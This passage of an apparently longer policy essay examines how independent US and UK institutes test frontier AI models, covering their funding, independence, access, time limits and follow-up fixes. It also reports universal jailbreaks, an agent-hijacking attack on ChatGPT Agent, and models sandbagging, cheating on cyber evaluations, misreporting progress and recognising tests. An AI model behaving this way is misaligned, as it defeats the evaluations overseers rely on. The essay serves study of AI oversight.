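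Other parts of the experiment apply less well to AI reviews. Emissions are a quantity with a legal limit, and the Gujarat auditors mostly knew the true figure or could easily have found it. An honest AI reviewer can still miss a dangerous ability, because no instrument measures it. The factories also cut their emissions under a regulator that could punish them, whereas neither institute can punish companies. Random assignment needs many reviewers, and only a few teams can test a frontier model for weapons risks. Back-checks, however, need only two teams. The second could repeat a sample of the first team's tests, and the first would take more care if it knew this might happen.

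### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation offers an example of a government reviewer relying on the company's own staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it could never employ enough engineers to check everything itself. Boeing paid the engineers who did this work on the 737 MAX, and they worked within its management structure while representing the government.

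The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail much further, but the FAA never received full information about the change. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The House transportation committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of problems and not reported them, and that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's urging. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees acting for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

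CAISI and UK AISI employ their own testers, so model review is not delegated in this sense. But they still rely on the developer to explain how a model works and to tell them about changes made after the tests. MCAS is an example of such a change going badly wrong. The FAA had the statute, large staff and power to refuse a certificate that critics say CAISI lacks, but its legal power didn't help much when its managers had got used to deferring to the company.

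Congress's remedy kept the delegation in place. A December 2020 law required the FAA to approve the individual engineers who act on its behalf and barred companies from interfering with them. Lawmakers evidently thought the skill at Boeing was too hard to replace, and tried to protect the engineers who had it.

### Money, staff and legal standing

CAISI is very small. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the total nearer $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan that a federal technology fund is paying out over two years. Published comparisons with Britain differ because only some count the loan. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British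 one, while Transformer says that UK AISI has almost six times as much as CAISI. Both imply a British budget of about $80 million to $90 million.

| | CAISI (now CAISSI) | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | About $80–90 million |
| Staff | Under a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Parent body | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Science and technology department |
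| Legal basis | Executive decision, no act of Congress | Ministerial decision, no act of Parliament |
| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Head in autumn 2026 | NIST's director, acting | Henry de Zoete |

A reviewer that can't afford enough computing power or specialists is less independent, because it has to use the developer's tools and accept more of the developer's explanations. Transformer notes that the safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is consistent with CAISI having fewer resources, though it may have reported findings privately or in classified form.

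UK AISI and CAISI differ less in legal standing than in budget. A minister could close UK AISI, and a commerce secretary could close CAISI, without asking the legislature. UK AISI is more closely connected to the rest of its government, though. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Those links help it get its findings heard, but they also make it less independent of what the prime minister wants from the AI industry.

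### The removal of Collin Burns

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became director of CAISI in April 2026 and held the job for four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, and that he had moved across the country and given up equity in the company to take the job.

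Those ties gave some reason for concern. The director of a body that tests Anthropic's models had recently worked there, presumably still had friends there, and might go back. If the White House had learned this late and applied a general rule, the removal would have looked like ordinary ethics enforcement. But giving up the equity was the standard remedy for the financial conflict, and a reviewing body can deal with most of the rest by keeping the director out of decisions about Anthropic.

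The timing also suggests another motive for requesting Burns's resignation. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to loosen its limits on military and surveillance uses, and a federal judge later ruled against the label. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal story, reports that some officials felt the request stemmed from this feud. Outsiders can't easily separate the two motives, and both may have played a part. Either way, later directors know that the White House can remove them quickly.

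Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites a department official who said everyone had understood the appointment was temporary, so his departure is weaker evidence of pressure. In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that a White House office had recently asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to spare the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the unit more prominence and money.

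I would be a mistake to treat the security agencies as a refuge from this.

 

The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes a politically motivated purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025 and says that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. It also reports that some developers made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions. A company with that sort of access can appeal to officials above the reviewer, even if the testers are independent.

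### What else the government asks of the reviewer

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose mission, as Transformer quotes it, is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick extended that mission to the unit when he renamed it in June 2025. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* quotes him as saying that it would "evaluate and enhance US innovation" while keeping systems secure. Promoting growth and protecting security are usually compatible, since a model that leaks secrets is also bad for business, but they conflict when testers find a serious problem a week before an important American launch.

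CAISI's work on Chinese models raises the same doubt about its independence. In September 2025 it published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick presented the report as proof of American dominance. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ted Budd praised such work for helping businesses to "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

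The figures may well be right, and buyers benefit from having them. The risk is bias in what CAISI chooses to test and publish, because officials who value it for showing that American models are better will be less pleased by a report that one of them is dangerous. Readers can check whether CAISI ran the same tests on both countries' models and published the American models' weaknesses in as much detail. That became harder in June 2026, when the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

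The British government has a similar conflict of interest, but over investment rather than national rivalry. It has signed cooperation agreements with companies whose models its institute tests, and a government that hopes a company will build data centres in the country has a reason to avoid a public quarrel with it over a test result. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) covers the use of Anthropic's models in public services, and ministers announced it on the day they renamed the institute. A July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI covers public services, infrastructure investment and more sharing of technical information with UK AISI. These agreements are not legally binding, and they may well have improved the testers' access.

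### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

Under the June 2026 order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists on 9 October 2026, objects that the same director both sets the standard and judges models against it. No qualified outsider is in a position to catch a mistake, and the director's office has little reason to notice if it has set the threshold badly.

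Liu somewhat overstates the overlap, since the order requires the Treasury and CISA to set the threshold jointly with the NSA. But the NSA has much more expertise in offensive hacking than the other two, so its view will probably prevail. The benchmark is also classified, which rules out the usual remedy of letting outside researchers criticise it.

She proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, non-profit bodies that do long-term technical work for the government. She names four candidates, at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University. The centres have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't take money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted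 partners.

This would deal well with the companies' influence but less well with the government's. The Department of War would designate the assessors, and the NSA is part of that department. Liu counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. They do help with speed, but an assessor that depends on the department for its next contract may hesitate to tell one of the department's agencies that its threshold is wrong. Her model is FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, where the cloud company commonly hires its own assessor. Copying that arrangement would bring back the Gujarat problem. Adding an assessor would also take time, and the order allows at most 30 days before the trusted partners get the model.

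The present arrangement leaves a little room for other civilian testers. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, CAISSI, the NSA's AI security centre and CISA jointly wrote the October guidance on actions that agents take without instruction. Such joint work could give the NSA an informed critic, if CAISSI's staff feel free to disagree.

### The request to keep models from British testers

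On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the US official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

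The stated reason was to secure American systems before partners got the models. That reason has some force for a model that finds software flaws, since even a friendly government could use such a model to look for weaknesses. The request also set an order for testing rather than banning it. But a finished model is released within a few weeks, so waiting for another government to finish could leave the British no time to test.

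It is less clear how much the request changed. Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI, and Mint treats this as a sign that the company was complying. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter to a parliamentary committee in which de Zoete, the institute's director, gave a different reason, that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model. He also said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The institute was therefore getting some models but not others before the report appeared, and it remains uncertain why it did not get Anthropic's.

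The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report from 11 October that the administration had already reversed the policy. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the restored access the next day. Asked whether it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

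UK AISI has one kind of independence that CAISI lacks, because the White House can't dismiss its director or stop it publishing. For about three weeks, though, the White House could perhaps do something as effective by speaking to the companies. UK AISI's independence matters for American reviews too, because it might still find a flaw that CAISI missed or kept quiet about. Two institutes that test the same model and answer to different governments are the nearest thing in this field to the Gujarat back-checks.

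### Keeping skill while limiting influence

A reviewer that kept its independence by hiring nobody from the companies would struggle to test anything, because most people who know how frontier models fail learned it by building them. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that such people could easily earn more in industry, and that the government should recruit them for "tours of duty".

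People on a tour of duty will need another job afterwards, and research on other industries suggests that this can make them either more lenient or stricter. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts inflated the ratings of firms they were about to join. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US securities regulator and found mostly the reverse. Those heading for private practice enforced the law more aggressively, apparently to show how good they were, though the pattern was weaker in Washington. An AI tester probably has both motives, because finding a spectacular jailbreak and being easy to work with are both good for a career.

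Some rules would limit the risk with a modest loss of expertise. Testers could be required to sell their shares, stay off reviews of a former employer for a year or two, and wait before joining a company whose model they have just tested. These rules would be harder on a small team because, with only five large developers, keeping two or three people off a review might leave CAISI with nobody who knows the subject. More staff would make strict rules easier to keep. A long waiting period would also put off the people Kratsios wants.

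Company engineers can still explain a model and get the testing tools running, but the reviewer should choose the tests and write the conclusions. The Gujarat design suggests paying for reviews from a pool that doesn't depend on the findings, such as several years of public funding or a levy on all large developers. Neither funding source would have protected Burns, but a fixed term, with removal only for stated reasons, would help in such cases if the courts upheld it.

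### Where the bills stand

The AI Security and Innovation Act, from the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would write CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. The bill would provide $20 million a year and order a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. Transformer's sources say some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the departments of Energy, State or War, partly because the Commerce Department has a duty to promote growth.

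Obernolte thinks CAISI needs about $100 million a year. FedScoop reports that he proposed that sum in committee but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what CAISI would need. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that capped the figure at $20 million. Even $100 million would only bring CAISI's funding to about the level of UK AISI's.

The Great American AI Act is broader. Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan published it as a discussion draft on 4 June. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it would authorise the $100 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2029. CAISI would also license private organisations to audit models, though developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. The draft would override state laws on the development of frontier models. Transformer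 reports that this left it almost no chance of passing in the present Congress, because most Democrats found the clause too broad.

Two other bills deal with recruitment. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act, introduced in February, would write CAISI into law, make it easier to hire technical experts and require audits of temporary fellows, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes the BRIDGE AI Act, which would bring specialists from companies and universities into CISA through a pilot programme.

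Any of these bills that hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the present Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, had said she would support the $100 million. More money looks fairly likely if someone introduces a new bill. The money would give CAISI more testers and make it harder to abolish, but a president could still dismiss its director after four days unless Congress also protected the post.

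## Whether the reviewer had enough access, time and the right tests

An independent reviewer can still miss a dangerous flaw if the developer gives it too little access to the model or grants that access too late. "No serious problems found" might mean that the model is fairly safe, or only that two people spent three days sending it questions. A reader needs to know how the testers worked, and do a little arithmetic, to tell which.

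### What each level of access lets a reviewer find

At the shallowest level of access, testers send the model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access. Testers can learn whether the safeguards stop a given request, but much less about what the model could do if the safeguards failed, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have answered. Companies have little reason to object to this access, since they are about to sell it to everybody. Some still limit the rate of questions so tightly that long tests become impractical.

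The next level of access, which CAISI often gets, is a version with reduced safeguards, or "helpful-only" model. The objection is that this is the most dangerous form of the product, and a leak or accident at the reviewer could release it without protection. That worry is reasonable, given the incident with agents in UK AISI's cyber tests. On 1 October 2026, UK AISI described the security changes it had recently made to its testing and the work that remained.

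Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often hide it from customers or show them only a summary. A tester who can read it has a better chance of telling whether a model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it held back. Developers also use separate models as safety monitors, and a monitor's reasoning can show why it let a harmful request through. When UK AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, it had helpful-only versions and could read a safety monitor's reasoning. It found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Without a comparison test using ordinary access, it's hard to say how much the extra access helped. Companies are reluctant to share raw reasoning partly because a rival who obtained it could use it to train a cheaper imitation.

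Testers can use information about training and safeguards to decide where to look. For example, internal documents might show that a filter covers biology but not chemistry. Training records can also reveal that a model was trained on the test questions, which would inflate its score. Companies object that the records contain trade secrets, and privacy law or export controls may limit who can see some of them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators rarely if ever received training data or even basic documentation of training and deployment. Companies also often declined to promise not to train on the evaluators' questions, and such training would make those questions unreliable for the next review.

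The deepest access is to a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Testers who have the weights can retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, or study its internal activity. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes "deception probes" that check this activity for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. On small models, the probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that used only the model's output got worse as tasks became harder. On a larger model with a more complex task, both methods became less accurate. This weakens the case for sharing the weights of large models, which are the ones governments most want to test.

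Companies object most strongly to sharing weights, because anyone with a copy has the product and can run it without the safeguards. One compromise is for testers to work at the company's offices. Another is a secure enclave, protected hardware on which the reviewer can run private tests without taking the model away. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried an enclave, but only on small systems that were not in production, according to Brundage and colleagues.

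More access doesn't improve every test. For example, a tester has to look like an ordinary customer to learn whether a developer would notice somebody splitting a harmful project across several accounts.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues use access, time and methods to define four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can support. They were thinking mainly of private auditors, but the levels are just as useful for judging a government review.

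| Level | Typical length | Typical access | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, visible reasoning, some filters switched off, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company conceals |
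| 2, moderate | Months | Partial view of the model's internals, testing logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Several years | Weights, training data, any relevant record or employee | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
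| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

In January 2026 they considered level 1 the peak of current practice and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

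A government review that gets a helpful-only model and a monitor's reasoning has some of the access that level 2 requires, but level 2 also takes months. A review confined to the 30-day window in the June 2026 order can therefore hardly get beyond level 1, however good the testers are. Work started before the window under CAISI's own agreements could help a review go further. Experience could also help, because a team that has tested a developer's last five models starts on the sixth with working tools and some idea of where the weak points are.

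Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, though they call the uncertainty very high. At those prices, if CAISI spent its whole $10 million a year on audits, it could pay for roughly 17 to 33 a year at level 1, or at most ten at level 2.

For now, the January levels are probably more usable than later standards, which were still being developed in autumn 2026. An international network of government testing bodies met in Seoul that July to continue outlining good practice in evaluation. On 12 October, UK AISI published its view of which technical practices AI developers most urgently need and how it would help develop them.

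### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

UK AISI measures the strength of safeguards partly by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes, because it still had a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new attack. UK AISI had by then found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

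If a review gave one expert four hours, that would have been ample time to find a jailbreak in the first model. The expert would have found nothing in the second, even though a few more hours would have produced a working jailbreak. A short review of a well-defended model tends to find nothing whether or not a jailbreak exists, which makes it more like an endorsement.

The comparison covers only two models, and both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. UK AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily in other areas, and basic attacks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, since differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness. A good result for one model and one danger is therefore weak evidence about other models or dangers.

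Expert hours are also becoming a less reliable measure. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so an attacker may be able to replace some expertise with computing power. Developers automate their own searches too. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-5.6* system card that it used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to look for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, a tenth of CAISI's annual appropriation. A small government team can't outdo a company at searches on this scale, so it is more likely to add something by trying different kinds of attack, or by using what it knows about real weapons programmes and hacking groups.

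### What fits into 30 days

Finding a jailbreak may take only seven hours of a 30-day window, but testers have other work to do. The window contains about 21 working days. Suppose testers need three to connect to the model and check their tools. They may then have to adapt the software through which the model attempts its tasks, which once took UK AISI two weeks for its cyber tests. That would leave about eight working days to run the tests, report any flaws, wait for fixes and test again. Retesting takes time because blocking one jailbreak doesn't show that a new one would be hard to find.

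If the expert time needed rose another 40-fold, a single search would take about 280 hours. That is seven weeks for one person, or about nine working days for four people who could divide the work perfectly. Such a rise is not guaranteed, but a review period long enough for today's safeguards could become too short as they improve.

Many outside testers have had less than 30 days for testing. Brundage and colleagues found that testing rarely lasted more than a few weeks and that developers often cut it to days, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months. Testers can lose more time if a connection fails hours into a test, or if the developer updates the model halfway through and invalidates the earlier results. Named cases of shortened testing are hard to find because the contracts are usually confidential and system cards often omit such details. The closest recent case is Claude Mythos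 5.1, which Anthropic released without giving it to UK AISI.

A full 30 days would therefore be an improvement for many testers, though the order sets it only as a maximum. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that access is also subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These requirements address some of the companies' objections to deeper access, but testers lose days of testing if the two sides start negotiating them only when the model arrives.

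### What 60 failed attempts can show

Suppose testers make 60 independent attempts to jailbreak a model, and every one fails. If p is the true chance that an attempt succeeds, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of failed attempts gives the approximate upper limit.

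Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts on a model, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that all of them fail is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the chance of at least one success is more than 99%. A model can therefore get a perfect score in the review and still be almost certain to fail in use.

| Failed attempts in the review | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
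|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The true rate could be far below the 5% upper limit, or even zero. But to be reasonably confident that an attacker's overall chance of success is below 10%, the reviewer needs nearly 30 failed attempts for every attempt the attacker will make. An automated test can run that many, but a few experts working by hand probably can't.

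Real attempts are seldom independent, so sixty rewordings of the same idea may be little more likely to succeed than one attempt, and an attacker with a better idea faces different odds. A developer may also ban an account long before its hundredth try, and a successful jailbreak may produce an answer that is wrong or that the attacker can't use. A universal jailbreak is more serious because, once someone has found it, others can reuse it until the developer fixes the weakness.

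The same arithmetic applies to tests of ability. For the results it published in December 2025, UK AISI normally had each model attempt each task ten times. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 26%. Averages over many tasks are much more precise, but they don't show whether a model can do the one task that worries officials most.

### Weak efforts to draw out ability

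Even thousands of attempts can make a dangerous model look safe if the testers don't draw out its full ability, a process evaluators call "elicitation". The model may fail at a task because it had poor tools or because the testers stopped it too soon.

Testers usually limit how much a model can do on each task, often by capping the tokens (fragments of words) it may process. Older models gained little from a higher cap because they failed to stay on task. UK AISI, working with the testing company Irregular, found that this began to change for cyber tasks in late 2025, when new models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens.

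In mid-2026, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that raising the compute caps changed both the difficulty of the tasks agents could solve and how fast the frontier seemed to advance. The tests covered seven benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. If a model's score is still rising when the testers stop, it is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

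In the American system, if the cap on the testing budget is too low, a powerful model could fall below the threshold for a covered frontier model, and outsiders can't check the cap because the benchmark is classified. A well-funded attacker has no reason to stop at the testers' budget. A good report would show scores at several budgets and whether they had levelled off.

Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the answer by a forbidden shortcut may lack the skill the task was meant to measure, although the cheating is itself worth knowing about. Software bugs can distort results too. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* argues for reading the record of a model's actions as well as counting its successes. Two models with similar pass rates may differ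 in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress.

### Models that recognise a test

A model could also behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. More attempts wouldn't help, because each one would sample the same untypical behaviour.

Models can "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, when told to. UK AISI confirmed this even for freely downloadable models several generations behind the frontier. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for unprompted sandbagging and found none in which a model reasoned about underperforming. In a few cases, though, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The search relied on what models wrote in their reasoning, so it could have missed a model that sandbagged without writing about it.

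A model may need little information to recognise that it is being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI described an experiment with an agent called OpenClaw inside a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. This doesn't show that the agent would have behaved differently because of what it learned. But reviewers can no longer assume that a model will mistake an artificial test for ordinary use, and they should report whether they looked for signs that it recognised the test and how often they found them.

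### The version tested and the version released

Even if a developer leaves a model unchanged after testing, the product around it can change. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". Their examples include connecting a new tool, relaxing a filter or replacing the model that screens requests. They warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

Changes made after testing can make a system safer or more dangerous. OpenAI said it would keep searching for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after release and fix those that people reported, which should make the released system safer than the one the testers saw. Adding a tool that lets the model run code on a customer's computer could make it more dangerous. Little published research measures how often such changes would have altered a reviewer's conclusion.

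Testers may not have the model version they think they have. Some providers switch to a weaker or compressed model when their systems are overloaded, without telling the evaluators. At assurance level 2, auditors compare statistical signatures of the tested and released models to check that they match. Without such a check, the reviewer has to take the company's word. The reviewer can at least label its results accurately, as UK AISI did in November 2025 when it described one of the models it had tested as a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5.

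### A review limited to hacking

The review in the June 2026 order covers only cyber capabilities, as does the framework that followed. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the framework as cybersecurity assessments of what frontier models can do in an attack.

One omission is biology. UK AISI asked people without specialist training to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This shows a risk that a test of hacking would miss, although it doesn't mean that novices can make weapons, because writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out.

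A capability benchmark doesn't test a model's safeguards. A test of one model also doesn't cover the special versions that a company may supply to particular customers, sometimes with different safeguards.

A narrow review can be reasonable, and it misleads readers only if they mistake it for a general one. With 30 days and a small staff, a thorough test of one danger may be more useful than a superficial test of six, and the NSA knows more about hacking than about pathogens.

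### What a report should state

Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for a level 1 audit, in which an auditor with three weeks of API access found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. (An API is the connection through which software sends queries to a model.) This is much better than "no problems found" because it includes the time, the access and the danger tested. But it omits the number of testers, the number of attempts and the system's version. A reader needs at least the following, shown here with invented details.

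| What to state | Too vague to judge | Specific enough to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Early access to the model | Queries and visible reasoning, with and without safeguards; no weights or training records |
| Days | Tested before release | 14 working days, ending nine days before public release |
| Staff and effort | Tested by experts | Six testers, 310 hours of work, 2,400 automated attempts; scores still rising at the largest budget |
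| Model version | The product's name | The exact version tested, with later changes to the model, filters and tools |
| Risks left untested | No mention | Chemical weapons, uninstructed actions by agents, misuse spread across several accounts |

A reviewer could usually publish all of this without helping an attacker, since none of it describes a working jailbreak or a classified task. If the reviewer can't say which risks it left untested, readers should assume it tested only the risks it names.

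## Whether findings led to fixes

Reporting a serious flaw reduces risk only if someone acts on the report and the action works. Supporters of pre-release review describe four ways reviews can lower risk. Most directly, testers can find a flaw that the company then fixes before the public gets the model. A review can also give defenders time, if the developer lets browser makers, banks and hospitals use a powerful model to patch their software before attackers have anything similar. A company that expects capable outsiders to attack its safeguards may build better ones to begin with. Finally, officials learn what is coming and can warn people, even if the model doesn't change.

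The argument is strongest where government testers have something the company lacks. They know about real weapons programmes and hacking groups, and because they test models from several developers, they can try a trick that broke one company's safeguards on another's. They also lose no revenue if a release is delayed. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes work with the US nuclear security agency in which the government supplied the nuclear knowledge and Anthropic supplied the technical skill. Much of that knowledge is secret, so a company could hardly get it by hiring. Anthropic reports that early results show the work succeeding in practice, but that is its own assessment.

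### What the steps add up to

Suppose a review finds 40% of a model's serious flaws, the company fixes 70% of those before release, and 80% of the fixes hold. These numbers are invented, but each looks respectable. The review then removes

0.40 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.224

or about 22% of the serious flaws. If the company and other testers would have caught half of these anyway, the marginal effect is about 11%.

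A reviewer could raise that marginal effect to about 17% by finding 60% of the flaws instead of 40%. It could get the same gain while still finding 40% if it looked where others don't, so that others would have caught only a quarter of the flaws it removed. A small government team may find the second approach easier.

Removing 11% of the flaws could reduce attacks by more or less than 11%, depending on how serious those flaws are and how many remain. One flaw that anybody can use may be worse than nine that need an expert. The number remaining matters even when flaws are equally serious. Suppose a model has ten serious flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The attacker then has about a 65% chance of finding at least one, and removing one flaw lowers that to about 61%. If the model had only one serious flaw, removing it would cut the chance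 from 10% to zero. Fixing a single flaw therefore reduces risk most in a model that is already well defended, where flaws are also hardest to find.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's best-documented success involved ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and operates a computer for the user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the product. Under certain circumstances, they could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent was using during a session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user was logged in.

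CAISI's testers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

The finding was serious and the fix very quick, but both came after release. CAISI used its early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released product. The early access may well have helped, but the case does not prove that pre-release testing works. OpenAI does not say how long users were exposed or whether CAISI tried the attack again after the fix.

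The case is better evidence that CAISI's testing added to what others had done. OpenAI and private testers had also tested the product. One private tester, FAR.AI, spent 40 hours on it and found three partial vulnerabilities, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*. The two flaws that CAISI found were still present after launch. Someone else might have found them eventually, but might not have told OpenAI.

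The fix was probably fast partly because CAISI's attack relied in part on conventional software vulnerabilities, which programmers know how to correct. The attack also used hijacking, a form of prompt injection, which is harder to stop. OpenAI has since described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully solved", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers*. Because the attack needed both parts to work, OpenAI could stop it by correcting the software vulnerabilities, without solving prompt injection.

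### Biological safeguards and Anthropic's classifiers

UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards included retesting from the start. Between May and August 2025, its testers attacked prototypes of the safeguards, then attacked them again after OpenAI strengthened them. The two teams met about once a week. The institute's reports led OpenAI to change the product, correct how it enforced its policies and retrain some of its filters. One group of flaws had let harmful material pass in or out without triggering moderation.

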